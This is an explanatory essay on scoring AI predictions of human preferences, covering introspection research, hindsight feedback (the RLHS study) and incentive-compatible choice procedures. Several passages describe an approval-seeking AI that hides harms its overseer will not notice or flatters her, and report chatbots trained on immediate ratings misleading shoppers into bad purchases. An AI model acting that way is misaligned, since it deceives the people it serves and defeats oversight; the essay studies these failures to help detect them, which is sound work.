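# Checking an AI's Predictions of Human Preferences Without Relying on Introspection

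## What is being checked, and why asking the person is not enough

Preference prediction is an AI system's forecast of what a particular person would choose, approve or want. Examples include a travel assistant choosing which flight to book for someone and a chatbot picking the answer people are likely to rate well. In AI safety, the person is often an overseer, someone whose judgments developers use to train, evaluate or correct a system. A check is a measurement used to score whether the forecast was right, and the obvious way to get one is to ask the person.

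Suppose the owner of a small publishing house asks an AI system to plan the replacement of the firm's accounting software. Plan A moves one department at a time over six months, and Plan B moves everyone over a holiday weekend. The system predicts that the owner would prefer A, but when asked, she says B. The disagreement alone does not show which of them is wrong. The system may have missed that she has been through a slow migration before and would rather have one bad weekend than spend six months running two accounting systems. Or she might be mistaken about her own preference, or not know that B would leave the firm unable to pay its authors for two weeks.

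"Prefer" can refer to what a person says, chooses, feels or later endorses. The owner says B. With the contract in front of her and her own money at risk, she might sign for A. During the move she will feel relief or dread, and a year later she will have some view about whether she would do it the same way again. These often agree, but a forecast that is right about one can be wrong about another, so nobody can score a preference prediction without deciding which one it was meant to forecast. Asking the owner yields an introspective report, which is what a person says they want, or why, from looking inward.

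### Why it matters who was wrong

This problem would only be a nuisance in accounting software, but it is more serious in AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people actually intend, because a system's mistakes about its overseers may be evidence of its goals.

Suppose developers train two systems on an overseer's ratings, and one comes to aim at what she values while the other comes to aim at her approval. As long as she sees everything and judges well, the two behave alike, because whatever serves her values also wins her approval. They behave differently where she can be fooled, because the approval-seeking system would gain from a plan with an appealing summary and a harm she will never notice. If that system knew exactly what she would notice, she would never catch it.

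Real systems have imperfect models of people, and their mistakes might reveal what they are aiming at. An approval-seeking system that misjudges its overseer will sometimes hide a drawback that she later discovers, or flatter her when she hates flattery. A system that aims at her values but misjudges them will more often urge a plan she doesn't want while disclosing all its drawbacks. Over many cases, the two systems should show different patterns of mistakes. The inference is quite uncertain, because incompetence also produces mistakes and any single mistake is consistent with either aim. There will also be less evidence as systems' models of their overseers improve.

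All of this fails if nobody can tell a mistake from a correct forecast. If we score both systems against what the owner says, the one that forecasts B gets full marks even if it only tracked what she would say. A system that correctly predicted she would endorse A after living with it loses marks. Training on those scores will push systems toward seeking approval.

### The evidence against introspection

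*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case against introspective reports. In one study, run as a consumer survey, the psychologists laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

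The same article describes an experiment by Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, in which women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the applicant and then reported how far each detail had swayed them. For judgments of her intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she would be, and 0.11 for how flexible. Other people, who heard only a summary of each detail, guessed the effects about as well as the readers did, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence and equally poor results for the other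 judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same shared theories about what ought to influence a judgment, and that the readers were right where the theory happened to be right.

That comparison gives a useful standard, because a person's report shows inside knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a description of the situation. An AI system with a log of an overseer's past decisions is also an outsider, but it has much more information.

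The studies have weaknesses, most of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They had looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly. And a detail can influence a choice without being its main cause, so someone who names another cause may be correct. Nisbett and Wilson also said that people may not know how they arrived at a judgment, but do know their own feelings, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. If they are right, the evidence casts doubt on the owner's reasons for answering "B", but not on the answer itself.

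Evidence from the same review suggests that process and content are less separate than that, though. In most of the experiments it covered that recorded both behaviour and self-report, a manipulation changed what people did but had no significant effect on what they said they felt. People can also know their present view without realising that it has changed. In another study, high school students who supported busing children to integrate schools joined a discussion in which a planted student argued against it, and most of them came out opposed. On average, they then recalled having been opposed from the start, even though the experimenters had reminded them that their original questionnaires were on file.

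Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) noted in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that *Telling More Than We Can Know* was perhaps the most cited article in its field, yet no experimental program was continuing its work. They had already started one. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the rejected one, then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants caught 46 of 354 swaps (13%) on the spot. Including swaps they mentioned only afterwards raised the figure to 26% at most. Swaps were no easier to catch when the two faces looked very different.

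Independent raters, who did not know which trials involved a swap, found people just as certain, specific and emotionally engaged when they explained a choice they had not made as when they explained a real one. Some people praised features that only the swapped-in face had. A few described the face they had originally chosen, mentioning a woman's smile when the photograph in front of them was solemn, so some trace of the real choice survived. The researchers named this effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010) reports it with jam and tea too. Tasters noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

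People may notice a swap without mentioning it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes a repeat of the exercise in which 41 people viewed colour photographs on a screen while an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56% of the 328 swaps as they happened. After the experimenters explained the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped, the share reported either during the session or afterwards rose to 92%. Pupils also widened at swaps that people didn't mention at the time. Of the ten participants who never objected during the session, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had simply given reasons for whatever was on the screen.

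Swaps were easier to notice in this setup than in the card trick, because there were more of them and participants had five seconds to look before speaking. Participants were also guessing which photograph a competition had rated higher, which is not quite a preference. On the first swap only 10 of the 41 objected, much closer to the 2005 figures, though 31 could pick it out later. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) suggests that part of the silence is deference, since people in its three experiments reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

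The owner's explanation of why she wants B is unreliable on either reading. People who miss the swap invent reasons without knowing it, but people who notice it and play along are inventing reasons too, and they may do the same with a confident AI system. Asking is more promising if people notice the swap, because they still have the knowledge and a better question might lead them to share it.

### The evidence that people do know

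The most careful recent work finds people well informed about their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In the main task people made 100 choices between two hypothetical homes to rent, each described on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards they reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the same weights separately, by fitting decision models to the choices. In the standard model each home gets a score

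w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where x is the home's standing on an attribute and w is the weight the person puts on it, and the person tends to take the home with the higher score. Other versions allow for shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute and ignoring the rest.

Reported and fitted weights correlated 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. These correlations are high, and those for homes were higher than most experts expected. When the team described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, their average forecast was 0.44; three forecast 0.80, and nobody went higher. About half the participants in the homes studies had decided on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowers the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

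People also passed the test that the readers of the job file had failed. Morris and colleagues showed outsiders every choice a participant had made and paid them a bonus for accurately working out the participant's weights. The outsiders did fairly well, but the participants did better without a bonus. Their correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

The conflict with the 1977 findings is smaller than it looks, because shoppers had no reason to think an item's position on the table affected their choice, whereas the participants choosing homes were shown all nine attributes that could affect theirs and told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues caution that people may have less access to their weights when the attributes aren't listed for them, and that the weights from such a task may not be the ones people use when renting a real home. Accuracy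 also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and participants' ratings of their own introspective ability did not predict it. Asking overseers how well they can introspect will therefore not identify the accurate ones.

The figures are lower in tasks less favorable to introspection. *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (2025), by Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, tested 727 people on tasks that induce 11 classic biases, including anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their judgment toward it. People's reports of how much each bias had affected them correlated with its actual effect at between 0.3 and 0.45. Correlations of this size show real awareness, but they are far too weak to establish whether the overseer or the forecast is right in a single disagreement.

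Asking a person about her preferences has another limit that better introspection would not remove. A match between her reported weights and her choices means that she knows how she chose, but she may still regret the choice.

### Wants, words and facts

An introspective report can go wrong in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart.

The owner may not know what she wants. She may never have weighed one bad weekend against six months of nuisance, and she may have made up her answer, "B", on the spot. Some psychologists think people form many of their preferences this way.

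Or she may know what she prefers and be unable to put it into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 people, who chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that would choose for them. The agent that saw a person's past choices got 74% of their later choices right (its match rate). The agent that had only the written instructions reached 71%, and an agent with no information about the person reached 65%. When the model wrote the instructions itself from the same 13 choices, the match rate was 73%, not reliably different from the rate with the choices themselves. So written instructions could work about as well as the choices, but people had trouble writing them. The gap is modest, but there is much less to say about a lottery than about a plan for a whole firm.

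The last possibility is that she knows what she wants, says it clearly, and is mistaken about the facts. She would never choose to leave authors unpaid, but she doesn't know that B does so. Ratings of AI answers can go wrong in this way because people usually give them before acting on the answer or checking it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that asked for a rating after a conversation with a chatbot and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. They revisited 71 of 182 conversations. Their ratings of trust changed, mostly downward, and they attributed this to things like checking outside sources. Eight people are too few to show how common such revisions are, but the pattern is what we would expect if people lacked relevant facts when they gave their first ratings.

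A remedy for one failure can be useless against another. Telling the owner about the unpaid authors gives her a fact she lacked, but it doesn't help her express an objection she can't put into words. Watching her choose removes the need for words, but if she hasn't heard about the authors, she will choose B as readily as she says she prefers it. And if she has no settled wish, giving her more facts and a better vocabulary may create one.

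### Three checks that ask for something else

One alternative is to ask the person again once the outcome is known. An immediate rating is given at the end of an interaction, before anyone knows its consequences, while a hindsight rating is given after the person has seen or lived through them. Hindsight helps most when the person lacked facts the first time. But she still has to give a verdict, which is hard because she must separate the quality of the plan from luck and compare it with a plan she never tried. Follow-up questions can also ask too much. The prompt that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built, for example, also asks whether the earlier conversation influenced the person's decision, which is the kind of question about causes that readers of the job file answered badly. Checking whether she has changed her mind also requires a record of her first rating, because she may not be able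 to report the change herself, as the students in the busing study could not.

Another is to have her choose with something at stake. In an incentivized choice, the decision may be carried out for real, so a person who chooses against her preference may end up with something she wants less. Ellis and Huang, for instance, drew one decision at random and paid the bonus according to the lottery the participant had chosen in it. Researchers call the preference they infer from such choices a revealed preference. The person doesn't have to describe her preference or explain her motives, but she does have to understand the options and pay attention, and her choice has to reflect what she wants rather than how the options were arranged. The stocking shoppers explained their choices incorrectly, but their choices were also wrong in a sense, because they depended on the position of identical goods.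 The shoppers had no money at stake, and the goods gave them no better reason to choose. Whether stakes would have changed how they chose is an open question.

Instead of asking the owner, researchers can track outcomes such as whether the firm still uses the software in two years, how often authors are paid late, and whether the accounts staff stay. If that takes too long, they can use a surrogate measure, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome, such as the number of calls for help in the first month. Once the tracking starts, it doesn't depend on the owner's memory or candour. But someone has to decide beforehand which outcomes count and how to weigh late payments against the contentment of the accounts staff. If those decisions are supposed to reflect what the owner wants, they have to come from her.

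## The case for judging again after the outcome

When the owner of the publishing house says she prefers Plan B, she is guessing what will happen over the holiday weekend and how she will feel about it. A year later she no longer has to guess, and she can notice that her authors are complaining without understanding accounting software. An AI system that advises her can influence her guesses, but by then it can't change whether the authors were paid.

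### The poster experiment

A choice can seem good on the day it is made and worse a few weeks later. For *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 female undergraduates five posters. Two were paintings, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their degree and career plans. All of them then rated the posters, and the experimenter left the room while each woman picked one to take home.

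Of the 21 women who had written about their careers, 20 took a painting (95%), compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons (64%). At the end of the semester, 25 days later on average, another experimenter phoned and reached 40 of the 43 women. The caller asked whether they still had the poster, whether it was on the wall, whether they would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it and how much money they would want for it. On a combined scale centred on zero, the women who had given reasons averaged −0.26 and the others 0.26.

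On the day they chose, the women who had given reasons rated their posters as highly as the others rated theirs, or slightly higher. Immediate ratings alone would have suggested that both groups had chosen equally well. The later gap is stronger evidence than it seems, because people usually grow to like things they have chosen, which should have made the gap smaller.

Wilson and colleagues think that explaining a preference draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, and it is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about a Monet. The women who explained their preferences gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although hardly anyone in the other group wanted one. Their ratings then closely followed their reasons. Once they were at home and no longer had to explain the poster, their usual taste presumably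 returned. The effect on later satisfaction looked largest among women who had taken few art classes, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, it matters for overseers, who often have to judge things they know little about.

The evidence that giving reasons lowered later satisfaction is better than the evidence about why it did. If the explanation were right, women who gave reasons and still took a painting should have been as happy as anyone else with a painting, but they averaged −0.10 against 0.23. The least satisfied were those who gave reasons and took a humorous poster, at −0.45, but there were only six of them.

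An experiment like this also needs a standard for a good choice. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had used expert opinion in *Thinking too much*, and found that students who analysed why they liked various strawberry jams agreed less with expert ratings than students who didn't. But a student who prefers a different jam from the experts hasn't made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues raised this objection, and for the posters they switched to the person's own later satisfaction. Scoring a preference prediction against a hindsight rating uses the same standard.

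There doesn't seem to be a published direct replication, and related studies give mixed results. In a later poster experiment, *On the benefits of thinking unconsciously* (2006), Dijksterhuis and van Olden found that people who were distracted before choosing ended up more satisfied. This partly fits the original result, since Wilson's comparison group had also been writing about something else. But according to Brain Blogger's *When To Think Less About Your Choices* (2014), people who chose immediately were no happier than those who deliberated, so deliberation may not have caused the harm. Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009), in *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, found no significant effect when people gave reasons before rating the options in a complex decision. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, surveyed more than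 4,000 people in the UK and found that asking for reasons first made almost no difference to how stable their political opinions were between survey waves.

Giblin, Morewedge and Norton (2013), in *Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering*, also used posters in a study of 133 students. Some thought carefully before choosing, and others let their minds wander until a poster came to mind. The two groups liked their posters equally and valued them at $6.58 and $6.71, respectively. This is a weak test of the 1993 result, because nobody had to list reasons and the researchers measured satisfaction the same day. But it shows how badly people can forecast satisfaction. A separate group of 101 people, who saw the posters and the exact instructions, overestimated both values and wrongly predicted a difference, expecting careful choosers to value their posters at $10.99 and mind-wanderers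 at $9.22.

The 1993 experiment is therefore a suggestive result from a small sample, and it isn't enough on its own to justify a training method. It is still a useful example of a preference that changed without any new facts, since the women could see the posters clearly when they chose and nobody had misled them.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Someone who rates an AI system's advice usually has less evidence than the women had. The owner can't inspect a migration that hasn't happened, and much of what she believes about it comes from the system she is rating.

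*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this problem into a theory and a training method. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue. It responds to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, usually right after reading them, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind that people preferred.

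In the theory, a person talks to an AI system until time k and then acts on what she has heard. The result is a trajectory, which is the sequence of states of the world, s, and of her actions, a, over the next N steps. Its utility is

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N,

where r is how good a step is for her, θ stands for her preferences, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. For the owner, the trajectory would include the weekend, the two weeks without payments, and the months of using the new software. How pleasant or impressive the conversation was doesn't enter the sum.

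At time k nobody knows the trajectory, so a rating at that point has to rest on an expectation. Write EU(s, z; θ) for the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she leaves the conversation in state of mind z. Her state of mind includes her beliefs, and it determines what she does next. Liang and colleagues define two values from this:

Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

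Hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is the person's own beliefs about the world after the conversation. P comes from a world model, a system that predicts how things are and what will happen, and w is the information the world model has.

The formulas differ only in where s comes from. If developers train a system on foresight value, it can raise its score by helping the owner get a better outcome or by making her more optimistic about a bad one, which is often easier. If they train it on hindsight value, making her more optimistic doesn't by itself raise the score, as long as w contains nothing that the system told her. When the world model is a language model, developers can do this simply by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The conversation still affects the hindsight value through z, as it should, because good advice works by changing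 what people do.

The world model will make mistakes too. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because those mistakes don't depend on what the system tells the person, so the system can't raise its score just by what it says. It might still learn to steer people toward options that the world model overrates. Whether a system can distort a simulation in such ways needs separate treatment.

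### A television with the wrong resolution

*RLHS* gives the example of a simulated customer who needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. The store's chatbot has details that the customer can't see. Set A costs $1,860 and has 8K, set B costs $1,010 and lists no resolution, and set C costs $1,438 and has 8K.

Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable set divided by the price the customer paid. B counts as unsuitable because nothing says it has 8K, so the possible results are:

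| Purchase | Utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Set A | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Set B | −1 |
| Set C | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback called B the most affordable TV with 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C, and the customer bought that.

Suppose, for illustration, that each customer leaves the conversation thinking there is a 95% chance that the recommended set is the cheapest one with 8K and a 5% chance that it lacks 8K. The foresight value of buying B is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. The foresight value of buying C is also 0.90, because the customer is just as confident. If anything, a real customer would prefer the conversation about B, which seemed to save $428. A world model with the product details gives hindsight values of −1 for B and 1 for C.

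Hindsight also has to stop somewhere, and a rating after N steps misses everything that comes later. Liang and colleagues prove that when we compare two ways of advising someone on N steps of hindsight, the error in the difference between them is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible values of a single step. With γ = 0.9 and steps worth between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 3.1 for N = 10, and about 0.05 for N = 50. They then consider an evaluator who is more likely to prefer the better of two histories the larger the difference between them. With a long enough view, this evaluator's choices come as close as we like to those of someone who could see the entire future.

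The proof assumes that a person looking back applies her real preferences and errs only at random. That assumption is reasonable for deciding how long to wait, but it means the theorem can't be evidence that people judge well in hindsight. They may condemn a sound decision that turned out badly by chance, or talk themselves into liking what they got.

### Training on simulated consequences

Letting people live through bad advice just to collect their ratings would be slow and sometimes harmful. Liang and colleagues instead used simulated hindsight, in which a model generates the consequences and an evaluator sees them before rating. In training, Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, simulated the customer, the evaluator and the world. It visited two stores, made its decisions, and picked the store whose service it judged more satisfactory, either immediately or after seeing the outcome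 of the purchase. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons per task to train two smaller Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses.

In the shopping task, the researchers rescaled satisfaction to run from −1 to 1, like utility. Under one training method, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback reached a nearly perfect satisfaction score of 0.97, but average utility was −0.71, worse than if customers had bought nothing. With training on hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. When the small model itself simulated the consequences, it did so less accurately, but utility was still 0.12. That supports the claim that a flawed world model can be good enough, at least in a simple store.

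Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping, although all of the additional training was about products. On a set of tests for made-up facts, where higher scores are better, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before the additional training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

A simulated evaluator is an obvious weak point, so the researchers compared it with people. In ten shopping scenarios, 30 people each visited the same two stores and chose between them. The majority chose the same store as the model in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is not many, and a majority vote leaves out the people who disagreed, whom a check on what one particular person wants has to account for.

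### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Half shopped with a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half with a version trained with hindsight. Each participant shopped in one of ten scenarios and was given a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants could ask about that feature and the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

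| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots got nearly the same immediate ratings, with the one that gave worse advice slightly ahead. Once buyers knew what they had bought, the ratings were more than a point apart. The near tie is close to the problem from the previous section, where an overseer can't distinguish a system that serves her values from one that seeks her approval. We can distinguish the chatbots by their hindsight ratings without knowing what either was aiming at.

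Higher immediate ratings went with higher utility among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, but there was no significant relationship among people who used the other one. A customer's first impression is a fair guide to honest advice until training optimises the advice to make a good first impression. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. It is perhaps the best argument for hindsight ratings, because developers do use immediate ratings as a target.

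An important limit of the study is that the researchers told participants what they needed instead of using their own preferences, and a single fact settled whether they had got it. The experiment clearly shows that people correct a judgment when they learn that they had a fact wrong. It doesn't show what happens when someone gets her 8K television and discovers that she never cared about resolution. Nobody took a television home, and the typical participant finished in about five minutes. The poster experiment comes closer to testing that kind of discovery, but it is much weaker evidence.

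The shoppers also knew which question to ask, but the owner of the publishing house had no reason to ask about payments to authors because she didn't know they were at risk. Hindsight could be even more useful to her than to the shoppers, because an outcome reveals the facts that matter even if no one listed them beforehand. Telling people more before they choose would be a good substitute only if someone already knew which facts to tell them.

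The results also call for caution because the experiments used Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and Llama-3-8B, from 2024, which are small and far less capable than current systems. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as world models do, which is plausible. But a more capable adviser might also find ways to mislead people that stay hidden even after the outcome, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

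### Consequences the person never sees

A chatbot trained with hindsight can still mislead a customer in a way that the purchase doesn't reveal. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A had them and cost $950, B had them and cost $770, and C cost $584 and didn't mention racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A would do. The customer bought A and got adjustable racks, so the purchase would have given it no reason to complain, but it overpaid by $180. Under the scoring rule, the purchase was worth 770 / 950 = 0.81, much better than the −1 from the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, which led its customer to C.

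This happened because the evaluator in training had learned only about the item it bought. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle hindsight", where the evaluator gets the full set of information, and in those runs satisfaction and utility matched more closely. Nobody has full information in real life. A year after choosing Plan B, the owner knows how B went but not how A would have gone, and she may be pleased with B only because she never learned that A would have been better.

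Simulation has an advantage over experience here because the owner will live through only one outcome, while a world model can generate the year after A and the year after B many times each. The hindsight value is an average over possible outcomes, so a single unlucky weekend doesn't determine it.

But a simulation can't easily supply her reaction. If the world model predicts that payments will stop for two weeks, she can decide for herself how bad that is. A prediction that she will be glad to have the move over with is itself a preference prediction, so scoring the original forecast against it would only compare two forecasts. Similarly, a written account of three weeks with a cat poster on the wall would have told the women in the poster study almost nothing new, unless it included how they would feel about it. Simulated hindsight is therefore most convincing when the simulation predicts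 plain facts and the person supplies the reaction herself.

### Second ratings in everyday use

Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected second ratings without simulating anything. BITE, the browser extension from their two-week study, has to time its requests for a second rating carefully, because nothing has happened yet if a request comes too early, and people get tired of requests that come at random.

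The BITE extension uses a language model to check whether each chatbot conversation fits one of nine topics, including travel, shopping and homework. If it does, a pop-up prompts the person to rate the answer. When the person later opens a Gmail message on the same topic, BITE counts the distinct words that the email and the conversation share, and divides by the number of distinct words that appear in either. If the result is above 0.5, BITE shows the original question and answer and prompts the person for new ratings.

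The email is only a hint that something has happened. It doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice or that the advice led to the booking. Two messages can share many words and be unrelated, and many consequences never produce an email.

People rated 71 conversations twice, with the second rating coming an average of 44 hours after the first. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 pairs and fell in 32 of those 40. The average change in trust was −0.38 on a five-point scale, which was statistically significant (p = .045). Relevance ratings changed in more pairs (54), but in both directions. Clarity ratings fell in 29 pairs and never rose, but this change was not significant (p = .068).

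This evidence is thin. The researchers tested five kinds of rating, and a standard correction for five tests would require a p-value below .01, which the result for trust doesn't meet. All 71 pairs came from the same eight people. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, so most conversations probably involved no large decision whose consequences could unfold over those two days.

The participants' accounts are more informative than the averages. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues with complete confidence, until a colleague pointed out that the policy no longer existed. She hadn't thought to doubt the description, so a more careful immediate rating wouldn't have helped. Another participant read several papers after discussing a school project with a chatbot, then raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. People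 can also discover later that an answer was better than it first seemed, and a check for regret alone would miss this.

A third participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily chatbots agree with people, and so more critical. When second ratings fall in a study like this, some of the drop could therefore come from surveying people so often rather than from anything that happened after the conversations.

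BITE recorded what people thought at two moments but had no independent measure of how things turned out, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't call either rating the correct one. When a person's trust falls, they may have found an error, may have come to expect more of chatbots, or may be judging the answer by things that nobody could have known when the chatbot gave it. Liang and colleagues didn't have this problem because they set the requirement themselves and knew whether each item met it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that future studies of people pursuing their own aims combine second ratings with objective measures of how the task went.

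## The case for choices with real stakes

A hindsight rating draws on facts that nobody had at the start, but it is still only something a person says, and the owner of the publishing house loses nothing by giving a careless or polite answer. Signing the contract for Plan B carelessly could cost her a great deal. Economists have long trusted choices like that more than answers to questions. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by the end of the 1950s, most experimental economists attached real stakes to the choices they studied.

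The reasons for using real stakes also apply to the owner. If a consultant asks whether she would pay $5,000 more to finish the move in one weekend, she can say yes without giving anything up, and saying yes may make her look decisive. If the $5,000 would really leave the firm's account, she has to weigh looking decisive against what else the money could buy. She also has a reason to read the contract and picture the weekend before she answers, which should make her less likely to invent an answer on the spot. And if she dreads a slow migration, that dread can affect what she signs even if she never mentions it.

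### Making the honest answer the best one

Stakes help only if people do best by answering truthfully. Economists call a procedure with this property incentive compatible, and it is easy to design one that isn't. In an example from Ohio State University's economics department, an experimenter asks someone to choose between an apple and a left shoe, and then between a banana and a right shoe. A single shoe is useless, so almost everyone prefers the fruit. But if the experimenter hands over everything the person picks, a clever participant will pick both shoes to get a pair. Similarly, someone who hates risk might choose a risky stock over a safe bond in every question, because a collection of stocks can be much less risky than any one of them.

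The usual solution is to have people make many decisions and give them what they chose in only one, drawn at random. Suppose a coin flip settles which of the two questions counts. If the participant answers honestly, she gets an apple on heads and a banana on tails. If she changes her second answer to the shoe, she still gets an apple on heads, but on tails she gets a useless shoe. Lying can make her worse off but never better off. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy proved in *Incentives in Experiments* (2018) that this holds generally, provided people never choose a gamble that is worse in some outcomes and better in none.

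Paying out on only one decision is also cheap, which would help anyone who wants to check an AI system's forecasts. A shopping assistant could predict 100 of a customer's choices between groceries, and the shop would have to deliver only what she picked in one of them. The customer doesn't know which choice will count, so she has some reason to take all 100 seriously, but a 1% chance for each is a weak reason. In *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, Healy (2020) warns that lowering the chance of payment may change how people behave, even though in theory it makes no difference.

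### Measuring how much someone wants something

A choice between two options shows which one a person prefers but not how strongly. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) introduced the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure, which measures strength by finding the most she would pay. In the common version, a buyer makes a bid for an item, and a random draw then sets the price. If the price is no higher than her bid, she must buy the item at that price. Otherwise, she can't buy it. Her bid affects whether she buys but not the price.

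Suppose an item is worth $8 to her, and every price from $0 to $10 is equally likely. With a bid of b dollars, her expected gain is

(8b − b²/2) / 10.

| Bid | Chance of buying | Average price if she buys | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 60% | $3 | 0.6 × (8 − 3) = $3.00 |
| $8 | 80% | $4 | 0.8 × (8 − 4) = $3.20 |
| $10 | 100% | $5 | 1.0 × (8 − 5) = $3.00 |

If she bids $10, she also buys when the price is between $8 and $10. That happens 20% of the time and loses her $1 on average, so overbidding has an expected cost of $0.20. If she bids $6, she misses prices between $6 and $8, which also come up 20% of the time and would have gained her $1 on average, so underbidding has the same expected cost.

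The random price is essential. If she had to pay her own bid whenever it was at least as high as the draw, an honest bid of $8 would gain her nothing, and she would do best by bidding $4. Her bid would then reflect her bargaining strategy as well as her preference.

The example also shows a weakness of the procedure, which gives her good reason not to exaggerate wildly but little reason to work out her value to the nearest dollar. The expected cost of a wrong bid is (b − 8)² / 20, so bidding $1 too high or too low costs her only 5 cents on average.

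People often find the procedure confusing, so Healy recommends explaining it as a list of simple choices. To find out what a cheeseburger is worth to a participant, the experimenter describes 2,000 choices: the cheeseburger or $0.01, the cheeseburger or $0.02, and so on up to $20. The participant names the amount at which she would switch to the money. The experimenter uses it to fill in the rest of her answers, then carries out one choice picked at random. The argument for honesty is the same as with the fruit and shoes. But an incentive-compatible procedure works only if people respond to it as the theory assumes. In an experiment by Brown and Healy, participants answered truthfully when each question had its own screen but not when the whole list was on one screen.

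A version of BDM could show how strongly the owner prefers Plan B. She names the smallest discount on Plan A that would make her switch, and the vendor then draws a discount at random. If the draw is at least as large as her figure, she gets A at the discount drawn. Otherwise, she gets B at full price. If she names $400, a system that forecast $500 was close and one that forecast $10,000 was far off, even though both correctly predicted that she would choose B at equal prices.

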